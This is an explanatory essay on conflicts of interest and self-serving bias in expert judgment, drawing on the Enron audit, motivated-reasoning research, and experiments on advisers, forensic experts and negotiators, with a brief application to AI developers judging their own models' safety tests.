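# How financial and career incentives bias expert judgment at the moment of decision

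## What a conflict of interest is

A person has a conflict of interest when they owe someone an impartial judgment and also gain from one particular answer. Physicians can have one when they prescribe, and financial advisers can have one when they recommend a fund. Auditors nearly always have one. They are outside accountants who examine a company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether investors and lenders can rely on them, but that company hires them, pays their fee and can end their contract.

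The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. One year the two disagreed about whether Enron could count the income from a transaction. According to a book quoted by Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm, Andersen's partners decided after much argument that Enron should leave the income out, but Enron's accounting chief declined to do so. Andersen then put the item on a list of proposed corrections, which Enron had to report only if they were "material", meaning large enough to matter to an investor. Enron's profit for the year was $105 million with the disputed income and $54 million without it. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, argued that the sum was immaterial when viewed in a particular way. He won the argument, and investors never heard of the dispute.

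The account is second-hand and leaves Duncan's state of mind uncertain, but his firm's stake is easier to establish. Enron was worth $50 million a year to Andersen, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Andersen kept Enron as a client even though its executives had questioned in early 2001 whether to do so and had listed several of the problems that later sank the company, according to an e-mail obtained by CNN/Money (2002). In December 2001, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told a hearing of the U.S. Congress that accounting is "much of an art". Speaking of a different Enron decision, which Andersen by then admitted was wrong, he said that his team had decided reasonably and in good faith. He may well have been right about the good faith, but it would not have helped the investors.

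### Primary and secondary interests

Most later definitions go back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's article *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). It defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare, the validity of research or the accuracy of accounts. The secondary interest is what the professional stands to gain or lose, which may be money but may equally be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) adds power and status to these secondary interests.

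There is usually nothing wrong with a secondary interest. Auditors have to earn a living, and a researcher who wants recognition may work harder for it. A secondary interest becomes a problem when it gets more weight in a professional decision than it should. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report on medicine, explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, but does not claim that money corrupts more.

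A scientist's opinions, training or favourite theory do not create a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* reserves the term for people whose judgment others rely on, and for cases where one of the competing interests should take priority. A physician whose patient has a contagious disease may have to choose between keeping the patient's confidence and warning someone at risk. That choice is hard, but it is not a conflict of interest, because neither duty is secondary.

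Thompson's conditions exist before anybody makes a decision, so a conflict of interest is a fact about a person's position. An auditor whose client pays her has one even if she has never slanted an opinion. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* likewise places the conflict in the situation, not in anyone's behaviour. Professionals still often hear the phrase as an accusation. The National Academies report that some institutions use "relationships with industry" instead to avoid giving offence, and object that the softer phrase hides the risk. They also reject the common distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because it suggests that a conflict becomes actual only once somebody has given in to it, at which point the right name is malpractice, misconduct or a kickback.

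Motives and decisions are often hard to judge directly, though professionals who resent conflict-of-interest rules tend to ask to be judged on one or the other. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and a serious attempt would mean prying into many people's affairs. Judging the decision works no better when the people who depend on it lack the knowledge to check it, or can check it only after the damage is done. An investor reading Enron's accounts could not have questioned the judgment about materiality, because she did not know that anyone had made it. Many professional decisions are also close, with respectable reasons on either side, so even a competent reviewer may find nothing to object to in any single one.

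The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. Likelihood rises with the value of the stake (relative to the person's usual income), the length and closeness of the relationship, and the amount of discretion the person has. Harm depends on what is at risk and how many people the decision affects, and it grows when nobody independent reviews the work. Andersen's conflict at Enron was severe by nearly all of these measures. Discretion probably deserves the most attention, because a stake can have little effect on a judgment that the rules already determine. Duncan lost the argument about the accounting but prevailed on materiality, where the standard was loose.

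Companies that build artificial intelligence now make similar judgments. A frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, tests its new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. It compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company decided in advance would require stronger safeguards. It publishes a system card, a report on the tests and the company's conclusions about safety, and decides whether to release the model. Users and the public rely on that judgment, while the company earns money by selling the model and loses ground to competitors if it waits. When a result is near the threshold, or the tests are poor, someone inside the company has to decide how to interpret the results. In Thompson's terms, this is a conflict of interest regardless of the character of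 the people involved.

### Corruption and sincere bias

A stake can distort a judgment through corruption or self-serving bias. In corruption, the judge gives an answer for gain while knowing it is false, whether or not she knows the right one. In self-serving bias, the judge's sincere opinion shifts towards the answer that benefits her. For example, a corrupt auditor signs accounts she knows are wrong, while a biased auditor signs them because her stake has led her to believe they are accurate.

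Deliberate collusion and unconscious bias can look identical from outside. Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores, collapsed in 1992 after overstating its earnings by $985 million over three years, which its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed. Investors who sued pointed to the partner in charge of the audit. The firm had denied him extra profit-sharing in 1988 because he had not sold enough of its services, and the next year he began selling to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. A jury found the firm liable on fraud charges. These facts about the partner's pay are consistent with either collusion or bias. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, who describe the case in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), think that auditors very rarely collude with clients on purpose and that most audit failures come from honest people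 who weigh the evidence in the client's favour without noticing.

Deliberate dishonesty and unconscious bias require different remedies. Someone who knowingly sells a false opinion can weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty, so heavier penalties or better monitoring will eventually make the sale not worth it. These measures deter an auditor much less if she believes her biased opinion is sound, because she does not think she is doing anything that a penalty applies to. The threat might make her more careful in general, but she cannot see the mistakes she would be guarding against.

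A second difficulty is that a court or professional body must prove a particular judgment was biased before it can punish it. The psychologist Jason Dana considers this perhaps the harder problem in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, an appendix to the National Academies' 2009 report. Researchers can show that a group with a stake leans one way, but the law usually has to deal with one person at a time, and that person can always say, truthfully as far as she knows, that she would have reached the same view without the stake. Congress could ask who had ordered the destruction of Andersen's Enron documents because shredding is a deliberate act, but an auditor's view on materiality gives an investigator much less to trace.

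Penalties are still useful. Dana accepts that they deter blatant corruption and can make people comply with rules on reporting their financial interests. A rule can also forbid the situation itself, such as an auditor owning shares in a client, so that the enforcer has to prove only the shareholding. But penalties may miss sincere misjudgments by people whose positions the rules allow. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* goes further and calls objectivity psychologically impossible for auditors under the present arrangements. That claim is stronger than its evidence, which consists of average differences between groups, because a group can be biased on average even if some of its members are not biased at all.

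### Measuring bias when nobody knows the right answer

Most professional questions have no known correct answer, so researchers can't directly measure the error in a judgment such as an auditor's valuation. Instead, they usually give the same evidence to people with different stakes and compare their answers.

In the early 1990s, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave every participant the same depositions and police reports from a real lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They assigned some participants to play the plaintiff and others the defendant, then asked each to predict what a neutral judge who had read the same file would award. Plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did.

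A little algebra shows why the correct award drops out. Call it *T*. Let *c* be any error that everybody makes, perhaps because the file is misleading. Let *p* be the amount by which the plaintiff's role pushes predictions up, and *d* the amount by which the defendant's role pushes them down. Then

plaintiffs' average = *T* + *c* + *p*

defendants' average = *T* + *c* − *d*

and the gap between the averages is *p* + *d*. The unknown *T* has cancelled, together with the shared error. Individual quirks remain in each person's answer but tend to average out over a group, which is also why the method can convict a group and says almost nothing about a given member of it.

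The gap could reflect bluffing rather than bias, since a plaintiff might privately expect a modest award but name a large one as a bargaining position. The researchers therefore kept the predictions secret from the other side, told participants that the predictions could not affect the judge, and paid them for accuracy. Participants then had good reason to state what they really expected, but the gap remained, which suggests that they believed their predictions. Most such experiments use students, and Dana concedes that the tasks differ greatly from the decisions of a physician with ties to industry, though he notes that a later study of working auditors found much the same kind of bias.

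A researcher needs a third group with no stake to tell whether a gap of *p* + *d* comes from bias on both sides or only one. The method also cannot detect the shared error *c*. This is a problem outside the laboratory because in some professions everyone has the same stake. If clients pay every auditor, comparing auditors with one another will miss any bias that payment produces in all of them. Researchers then have to look for differences in the size of the stake, or create the missing comparison group themselves.

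### Some research terms

In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns stakes by chance, so the groups differ systematically only in their stake. A gap between them larger than chance would produce is evidence that the stake caused it. In an observational study, the researcher records what people do without assigning their circumstances. Dana describes one by Spingarn, Berlin and Strom (1996), who found that hospital trainees who had attended a teaching session sponsored by a drug company were more likely than their colleagues to name that company's drug as the treatment of choice. The real setting is a major strength of the study, but the trainees who attended may have differed from those who didn't, which may explain some of the gap.

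An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how certain we are that it exists. One common version is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within a group vary. If auditors with a stake value an asset $10 million higher on average than auditors without one, and valuations within each group have a standard deviation of $20 million, the effect size is 0.5. If the valuations also follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the auditors with a stake would give a figure above the other group's average, so the two groups would still overlap a great deal.

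Publication bias is the overstatement of an effect that occurs when studies that find the effect are published more often than studies that don't. The overstatement is largest for small studies. Suppose the true effect size is 0.2 and several researchers each compare two groups of twenty people. The usual statistical test counts a result as significant only if the measured effect exceeds about 0.64. If journals publish only the significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate is more than three times the true effect, even though each researcher has reported honestly.

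## How a stake changes what an expert believes

An auditor can't simply decide to believe that a client's accounts are sound, so a stake can change her sincere opinion only through the ordinary work of judging: what she remembers, how hard she checks the evidence, how she interprets a vague rule, and when she decides she has seen enough. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means searching for, weighing and questioning evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one wants.

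### How a wish affects reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, without realising that they would have found different facts and rules if they had wanted a different conclusion. In one experiment she describes, researchers led some participants to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked them all to recall their own past behaviour. The first group recalled more examples of introverted behaviour and tended to recall them first. An auditor who hopes to accept a client's valuation might likewise think first of similar valuations that turned out well.

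An expert's wish for a particular conclusion may affect only which question the expert asks. In a study by Snyder and Cantor (1979), participants read a long description of a person and decided days later whether that person would suit a particular job. They tended to report extraverted behaviour if the job needed an extravert and introverted behaviour if it needed an introvert, although they had no stake in either answer. A stake might lead an auditor to ask "Can I accept this?" instead of "Is this wrong?", and the auditor would then look for reasons to accept it, because people ordinarily look for confirmation. Kunda thinks that motivation may also make the search more intense, but she found no experiment that settled whether it does.

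People judge evidence more harshly when it is unwelcome. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers among the men did not differ in this way, as they should have if heavy consumers knew something about caffeine that made them sceptical. The women differed only when the article described the risk as serious. In a later study, readers with a reason to dislike a finding about caffeine listed fewer strengths in the research behind it and rated its methods as less sound. Their complaints concerned real standards, such as sample size.

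What an expert wants to believe can affect her judgment more when the standard is vague. People tend to rate themselves above average, and Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found that they do it more for traits with several possible meanings and less when researchers tell them which definition to use. Without a fixed definition, each person can choose the meaning that suits her. An auditor has the same kind of choice when she decides whether an error is "material".

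A stake can also affect when an expert stops searching. Kunda suggests that a person who dislikes the answer so far may keep asking new questions, such as whether the method was faulty or the researcher incompetent, until she finds a reason to reject it. Kunda has less direct evidence for this than for the effects on memory or scrutiny, but the effect of stopping sooner on favourable results is easy to calculate. Suppose that a check on a borderline case comes out favourably half the time. Someone who accepts the first favourable result, and repeats an unfavourable one up to twice, will finish with a favourable result seven times out of eight, even if she carries out every check honestly.

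### The need for a justification

According to Kunda, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In her account, people who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't.

An experiment by Klein and Kunda (1989) illustrates both the bias and its limit. Participants watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Those who expected to be his partner in a quiz rated his ability higher than those who expected to be his opponent. The future opponents also thought that the average student would do better at the task and that luck mattered more, which made his score less impressive. But even they rated him above average, because they had seen him answer every question correctly.

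Too little information can also prevent the bias. Several earlier studies found that people like a stranger more if they expect to interact with that person. Omoto and Borgida (1988) told men little more about a woman than her preferences in food and colours, and those who expected to date her rated her no more favourably than those who expected a brief meeting. Kunda's explanation is that the men had nothing to build a case from. A stake should therefore have most influence when there is enough evidence to build a case but it is ambiguous enough to support more than one, as in much professional work.

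Kunda admits that her account of the mechanism is "by no means ironclad". Nobody can observe a memory search directly, and most of her evidence for it is indirect. The experiments also concern coffee, quizzes and dates, which are very different from an audit.

### An illustration: why ambiguity matters

The numbers here are invented. A judge must refuse approval to anything that exceeds a limit. Her estimate of each case equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She approves whenever her estimate falls within the limit. Let *x* be the distance by which a case really exceeds the limit, and let *b* be the amount by which her stake shifts her estimate in the favourable direction. Then

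probability of wrong approval = Φ(*b* − *x*)

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Distance past the limit | Wrong approvals with no bias | Wrong approvals with a bias of half a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 16% | 31% |
| 2 units | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 units | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The same bias adds about 15 wrong approvals per hundred cases at one unit past the limit, but only about 0.5 per hundred at three units. Even if the bias remained, better evidence that halved the standard deviation of the judge's error would cut her wrong approvals at one unit from 31 percent to 16 percent. The calculation holds the bias constant, but Kunda's limit implies that the bias would shrink as the facts became clearer, which would make the contrast between close and obvious cases even larger.

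### Paying people to be accurate

Kunda doubted that giving people a reason to be accurate would cure the bias, because someone who thinks harder can also build a better case for the answer she wants. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) paid people to be accurate after they had served one side. Their first experiment, with working auditors, could not separate the effect of a client's money from the effect of the relationship with that client, so they invented a business deal in which they could vary the two separately.

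For Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 112 people, with an average age of 24, through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about E-Settle, a firm that settled disputes online. The buyer and seller each stated publicly what they thought the firm was worth. Their agents endorsed that figure or suggested changes, and advised on the most the buyer should pay and the least the seller should accept. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

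The researchers paid the agents in three ways. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a bonus that depended on the sale price. Agents for the seller earned fifty cents for each million dollars of the price, and agents for the buyer earned fifty cents for each million below $30 million. A third group received $3, and their clients could choose to give them up to $10 more afterwards, which imitated the prospect of future business.

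Each agent also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to make it as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the firm at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. Slanting the figure could no longer help the client and might lose the agent the bonus.

The sellers' agents still gave an average private valuation of $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The midpoint of the two averages, $13.7 million, is close to the professors' figure, so the bias appears to have shifted the two groups by similar amounts in opposite directions.

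Moore and colleagues had also predicted that agents with more money at stake would be more biased, but the gap between the two sides' private valuations did not differ significantly across pay schemes. Even agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, leaned towards their clients. Pay seemed to have more effect on what agents told their clients. Among agents hoping for future business, only 17 percent endorsed the client's figure outright, compared with about half of the others, and the changes they suggested were mostly to more extreme figures. This difference is uncertain, because one of the paper's two statistical tests of it falls short of the usual threshold when recalculated.

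The failed prediction is weak evidence that money has no effect on belief. The experiment divided 56 agents between two sides and three pay schemes, which left about nine in each combination. Because the groups were so small and the valuations varied so widely, the gap under one scheme would have had to exceed the gap under another by roughly $8 million to be statistically significant, which is as large as the average gap. The stakes were also tiny. Moving the sale price from the buyers' agents' average to the sellers' agents' average would have changed an agent's commission by about $4. The reward for accuracy was only $3, or $6 for agents who bet on their own figure and won, so the experiment can't show that a much larger reward would also have failed.

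Moore and colleagues suggest why money might matter less than expected. An agent who is paid to argue a client's case can tell herself she did it for the money. An unpaid agent lacks that explanation, so she may find it easier to conclude that she believed what she said. They did not test this idea.

Experiment 3 used another 112 people and the same deal, but paid every agent a flat $9 and varied the agents' relationship with their clients instead. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes talking with them about things like home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents gave an average private valuation of $16.5 million and buyers' agents $11.3 million. Again, the agent's side affected the valuation and the researchers' other prediction failed. Agents who had got to know their clients were not significantly more biased.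 Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but in so small a group that difference could easily be chance.

### Forensic experts who believed they had a side

Most of these agents were young people playing a part for a few dollars. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested professionals who thought the work was real. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. They returned weeks later, met a real attorney and scored the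 risk of the offenders in four files. Everyone received the same files, but the researchers had randomly led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

The 108 experts scored each offender with two standard instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, with effect sizes of up to 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 means that about 80 percent of the prosecution's experts would score an offender above the defence experts' average. Not every expert showed the bias. The study compared the two sides only with each other, so we can't tell whether both sides' scores shifted or only one side's.

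Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the gap was clearer on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R. The PCL-R, on which a clinician rates psychopathic traits, leaves more to judgment than the Static-99R, which is an actuarial tool. The difference fits Kunda's account and the illustration above, although two instruments are too few to establish a rule.

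Random assignment matters here because real experts choose their cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Nine percent would take capital cases for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and they tended to be strong opponents of capital punishment. None would work only for the prosecution. When opposing experts disagree in a real trial, some of the difference may therefore have existed before they were hired. Murrie and colleagues removed that explanation by assigning experts to sides at random.

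Later experiments on allegiance have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert describe one in which letters from the defence or the prosecution shifted the judgments of people acting as expert witnesses, and another in which the same letters had no such effect. In their own study, 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The defence's experts rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average and the victim's lawyer's experts at about 27, but the differences among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance. When choosing the most important evidence, the defence's experts picked more that counted against the witness, though this difference was small and only just significant. The letters also presented each side's arguments, so the groups had read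 slightly different material.

A letter from an imaginary client may influence experts less than a real attorney with a real consulting job. This might explain why the later results are less consistent, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Judging one's own bias

The agents who valued E-Settle knew that they were biased, but underestimated how much. When Moore and colleagues asked those in Experiment 2 to rate from 0 to 10 how far their role had biased their private valuations, the average answer was 4.6. The sellers' agents thought that their role had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the professors'. (The text of the paper gives this gap as $2.9 million, which does not match the averages it reports.) The buyers' agents thought that their valuations were $0.13 million too low, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors'.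 In Experiment 3, 57 percent of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent were right.

The bias blind spot, a slightly different failing, is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. The psychologists Pronin, Lin and Ross named it in 2002, and surveys have since found it among forensic evaluators, the kind of professionals that Murrie and colleagues tested. Murrie remarked in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators consider themselves less prone to bias than their colleagues, and they suggest willpower and introspection as ways to correct it.

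Introspection is a poor check on motivated reasoning. An expert who examines her own thinking will find the reasons she collected, which may be good, but not the memories that never came to mind or the second test she saw no need to run. She can't see a colleague's reasons, but she can see who is paying him.

Trying to be fair does not seem to help much either. Kunda describes a study in which people judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views, and telling them to be objective made no difference. The bias disappeared when they were asked what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite. Attempts to apply similar remedies to expert witnesses have been disappointing. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants use a method from intelligence analysis, testing each piece of evidence against three competing explanations in a table, and found no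 significant improvement.

### Anchoring, loyalty or self-interest?

Something other than self-interest may have caused these results. Anchoring might explain the agents' valuations, because people's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have recently considered, whether or not they have a stake. Every agent had seen the client's figure before writing a private one, and the two were strongly correlated (0.63, where the maximum is 1). But the difference between the two sides remained after Moore and colleagues adjusted for the client's figure. The agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had given about prices. The researchers concede this, but reply that working professionals have even more reason to be consistent with what they have said in public.

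Kunda has a better argument against anchoring as the whole explanation. In many experiments, people who argue for a position they dislike come to agree with it more, but only if they feel they chose to make the argument. People who had no choice say the same things without changing their views. Kunda also suspects that anchoring may work through a one-sided search of memory. If so, anchoring would be one of the ways serving a client produces bias.

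Loyalty is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Agents on a flat fee gained nothing by favouring their clients in private, and Moore and colleagues agree that it is hard to call the agents' bias self-serving. The loyalty was thin, though, because it appeared between strangers and a friendly conversation did not measurably strengthen it. The agents may simply have learned to look at the firm from one side and been unable to stop. Murrie and colleagues' experiment does not settle the question, because their experts were paid, may have hoped for further work, and had an attorney to please.

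An experiment by Neuberg and Fiske (1987), which Kunda reviews, isolates a personal stake more cleanly, because the participants had no client to be loyal to and no figure to anchor on. All of them expected to work with a stranger, but only half expected their own reward to depend on how well the stranger performed. That half liked the stranger more after seeing the same self-description, at least when it contained nothing that clashed with their expectations. So a stake can change a sincere opinion by itself, although liking a stranger is a much simpler judgment than valuing a company.

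For professionals, changing the size or form of a fee may therefore do little if the expert still works for one side. Money still matters, because it is usually the reason she works for that side. Moore and colleagues could assign a side and a pay scheme separately, but Andersen's auditors got both from Enron.

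## Why it matters when the incentive is learned

Moore and colleagues' agents and Murrie's forensic experts all knew which side they were on before they read the evidence. If a stake biases a judge by changing how she reads the evidence, it should bias her less when she learns of it after reading. Several experiments have tested this by giving people the same evidence and the same stake but varying which came first.

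### Negotiators who learned their side late

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, returned to the lawsuit over the car and the motorcycle, in which the motorcyclist was suing for $100,000. Participants again read the testimony and privately predicted the judge's award. Each pair then had thirty minutes to agree on a payment. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to settle, the judge's award determined the payment. Half the pairs learned their roles as plaintiff and defendant before reading the testimony, and the other half learned them only afterwards.

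When the pairs knew their roles from the start, the plaintiffs' predictions of the award were on average $18,555 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was only $6,936. The pairs who knew early also failed to settle more often (28 percent, compared with 6 percent of the pairs who learned late).

Everyone knew their role by the time the bargaining began, so both groups had the same reasons to bluff or hold out for more. But one group had read the testimony already knowing whether they were plaintiff or defendant, while the other had read it before finding out. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this and related studies, concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, which is one part of motivated reasoning.

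The original experiment had only about fifty pairs in each group, and the effect on settlement is probably weaker than the results suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found that pairs settled less often if they knew their roles before studying the case, but the difference was substantially smaller.

### Advisers who learned of a commission late

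Unlike a negotiator, who may favour her own side, an adviser is supposed to serve the client. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) offered advisers a bonus for recommending a particular one of two investments. One investment was riskier but paid more on average, so the better choice was partly a matter of opinion. Advisers who knew about the bonus before they compared the investments recommended the one that earned them the bonus more often than advisers who learned about it afterwards.

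Two of the same researchers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, then built a game in which the evidence does point to a right answer. In the experiments in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), an adviser recommends product A or product B to a client who knows nothing about either. Each product is an urn of five balls, and the client receives the value of one ball drawn at random. Product A has three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, so it pays $1.20 on average. Product B is equally likely to be a good urn with four $2 balls or a poor one with two, so at the start it is also worth $1.20 on average.

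The adviser then sees one ball drawn from B. A good urn produces a $2 ball 80 percent of the time and a poor urn 40 percent of the time, so by Bayes' rule

probability that B is good after a $2 ball = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3

probability that B is good after a worthless ball = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4

A $2 ball therefore raises B's expected payment to about $1.33, which makes B the better recommendation, and a worthless ball lowers it to $1.00, which makes A better. The adviser also earns a 15-cent commission for recommending one of the products, so she has a conflict of interest whenever the ball makes the other one the better recommendation.

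The researchers first randomized the order of information for 299 advisers. For 213 of them, the ball and the commission favoured different products. Among these advisers, 79 percent of those who learned about the commission before seeing the ball recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the ball first. Order made no significant difference when the ball and the commission favoured the same product.

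A reduction of 17 percentage points helps, but it leaves a lot of bad advice. Advisers whose commission agreed with the evidence recommended the worse product only 11 to 14 percent of the time, so 62 percent is still far above the rate of ordinary mistakes or odd preferences. This is probably because every adviser knew about the commission when she made her recommendation. Changing the order can protect an adviser's sincere judgment of the ball, but it can't do much to stop her from knowingly recommending the worse product for 15 cents.

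Advisers also have to see the evidence before they learn of the incentive, not at the same time. In a further test, the researchers showed the ball and the commission on the same screen, and advisers behaved much as they did when they saw the commission first. An organisation that gives an expert the evidence and the fee arrangement together should probably expect the same result.

### Who asks to see the commission first

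In Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's main experiment, advisers could choose the order for themselves. Among people recruited online from the general public, 55 percent asked to see the commission first, compared with 45 percent of the 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or legal services.

An even split could mean that advisers didn't care which they saw first, so the researchers charged for the choice. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 41 percent of advisers still paid. When the charge was for seeing the ball first, 30 percent paid. Only about a tenth of the advisers' explanations expressed indifference. Of those who chose to see the ball first, 41 percent of the general sample and 53 percent of the professionals said they wanted to limit bias. Hardly anyone who chose the commission first gave that reason, and about a third said they were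 interested in the commission.

Advisers who wanted to see the commission first also behaved more selfishly in a separate task in which they always had a conflict of interest. In another task, advisers could choose not to learn their commission until after they had made their recommendation, which removed the temptation. About 55 percent of those who had preferred to see the ball first chose this, compared with about 32 percent of the others.

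So the choice of order says something about the adviser, which makes its effect hard to isolate. If people who look at the commission first give worse advice, they may simply be more selfish. The researchers got round this by giving only three-quarters of the advisers the order they had chosen and the rest the opposite. Let *s* be the difference in self-serving advice that comes from the kind of person who makes each choice, and let *o* be the difference that comes from the order itself. For advisers with a conflict, the results were

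advisers who got their choice: *s* + *o* = 19.5 percentage points

advisers who got the opposite: *s* − *o* = 0.3 percentage points

If order affects both kinds of people equally, *s* and *o* are each about 10 points, so the order of information mattered about as much as the difference between people who chose one order and people who chose the other. Direct comparisons within each kind gave nearly the same estimate of the effect of order. Advisers who had asked to see the commission first recommended the paid product 9.8 points more often when they did see it first than when they didn't. Those who had asked to see the ball first recommended the paid product 9 points less often when they got their choice than when they didn't.

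These advisers seem to have come close to deliberately deceiving themselves, which some philosophers have argued is impossible because a person would know what she was doing. They asked for the order that made self-serving advice easier, and it still made such advice easier for them to give. Some may have chosen that order only out of curiosity about what they would earn.

The advisers' beliefs are less clear than their actions. The researchers asked them how likely B was to be poor and compared their answers with Bayes' rule, on a scale where 1 is the correct response to the ball and 0 is no response. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, the response was 0.31 when the ball conflicted with the commission and 0.38 when it agreed, so they discounted unwelcome evidence somewhat more. But advisers who chose and saw the commission first also responded less to welcome evidence. They may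 have paid less attention to the ball overall, perhaps because they already had something else to think about. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call the evidence that early knowledge makes people more selective "suggestive, though weak". They asked about beliefs only after the recommendation, when an adviser might already have adjusted her opinion to fit her advice.

The commissions were tiny, and the researchers could not verify that the participants recruited as professionals were professionals. Raising the stakes tenfold and a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of order, but those versions had only 275 and 110 participants. The share of participants who chose to see the commission first rose from 13 percent when the commission was 1 cent to 41 percent at 15 cents, but only to 44 percent at 30 cents. The 13 percent figure is unsurprising, because looking first cost 5 cents, more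 than the commission itself.

In most organisations somebody else decides what an expert sees and when, so the researchers asked 498 people to choose what an adviser would see first. When they earned money if the adviser recommended the commissioned product, 58 percent chose to show the commission first, compared with 44 percent when they earned money if the client got the better product. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a manager who profits from biased advice may have some idea how to bring it about.

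### What people expect to do

An expert can also misjudge how she will behave once she has a stake, and may sincerely expect to put her duty ahead of her own interest. In *The Ethical Mirage*, Tenbrunsel, Diekmann and colleagues (2010) argue that people think mainly about what they should do when they predict their own conduct, but are moved more by what they want when they make the actual decision. Afterwards they tend to remember their behaviour as better than it was, or relax their idea of what was required, so they stay confident about the next decision and find it hard to learn from experience. The article is a theory based on other people's experiments.

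In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then gave 50 other women what appeared to be a real interview for a research assistant job, and the interviewer asked half of them the same questions. All 25 answered every question, though some politely asked why he wanted to know. The women who imagined the interview mostly expected to feel angry, but those who went through it more often reported fear.

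These women had done nothing wrong, and nobody was relying on them for an impartial judgment. The predictions and the behaviour came from different people, so the study can't show which individuals misjudged themselves. But a gap between 68 percent and none is too large to be chance, and the reason for it seems relevant to experts. It is easy to imagine refusing when there is no job to lose and no interviewer in the room. An auditor who says she would drop a dishonest client is probably sincere, but her promise is poor evidence of what she will do when the client is waiting for her signature.

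### Signing a pledge first

If people mean well beforehand and weaken later, a reminder just before the temptation might help. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people cheated less when they signed an honesty pledge at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. They ran two laboratory experiments and a field study of a car insurer's customers. Drivers have a reason to under-report their mileage, since low mileage can mean a lower premium, but those who signed at the top reported about 10 percent more miles than those who signed at the bottom. The remedy cost nothing, and the finding became one of the best known in behavioural science.

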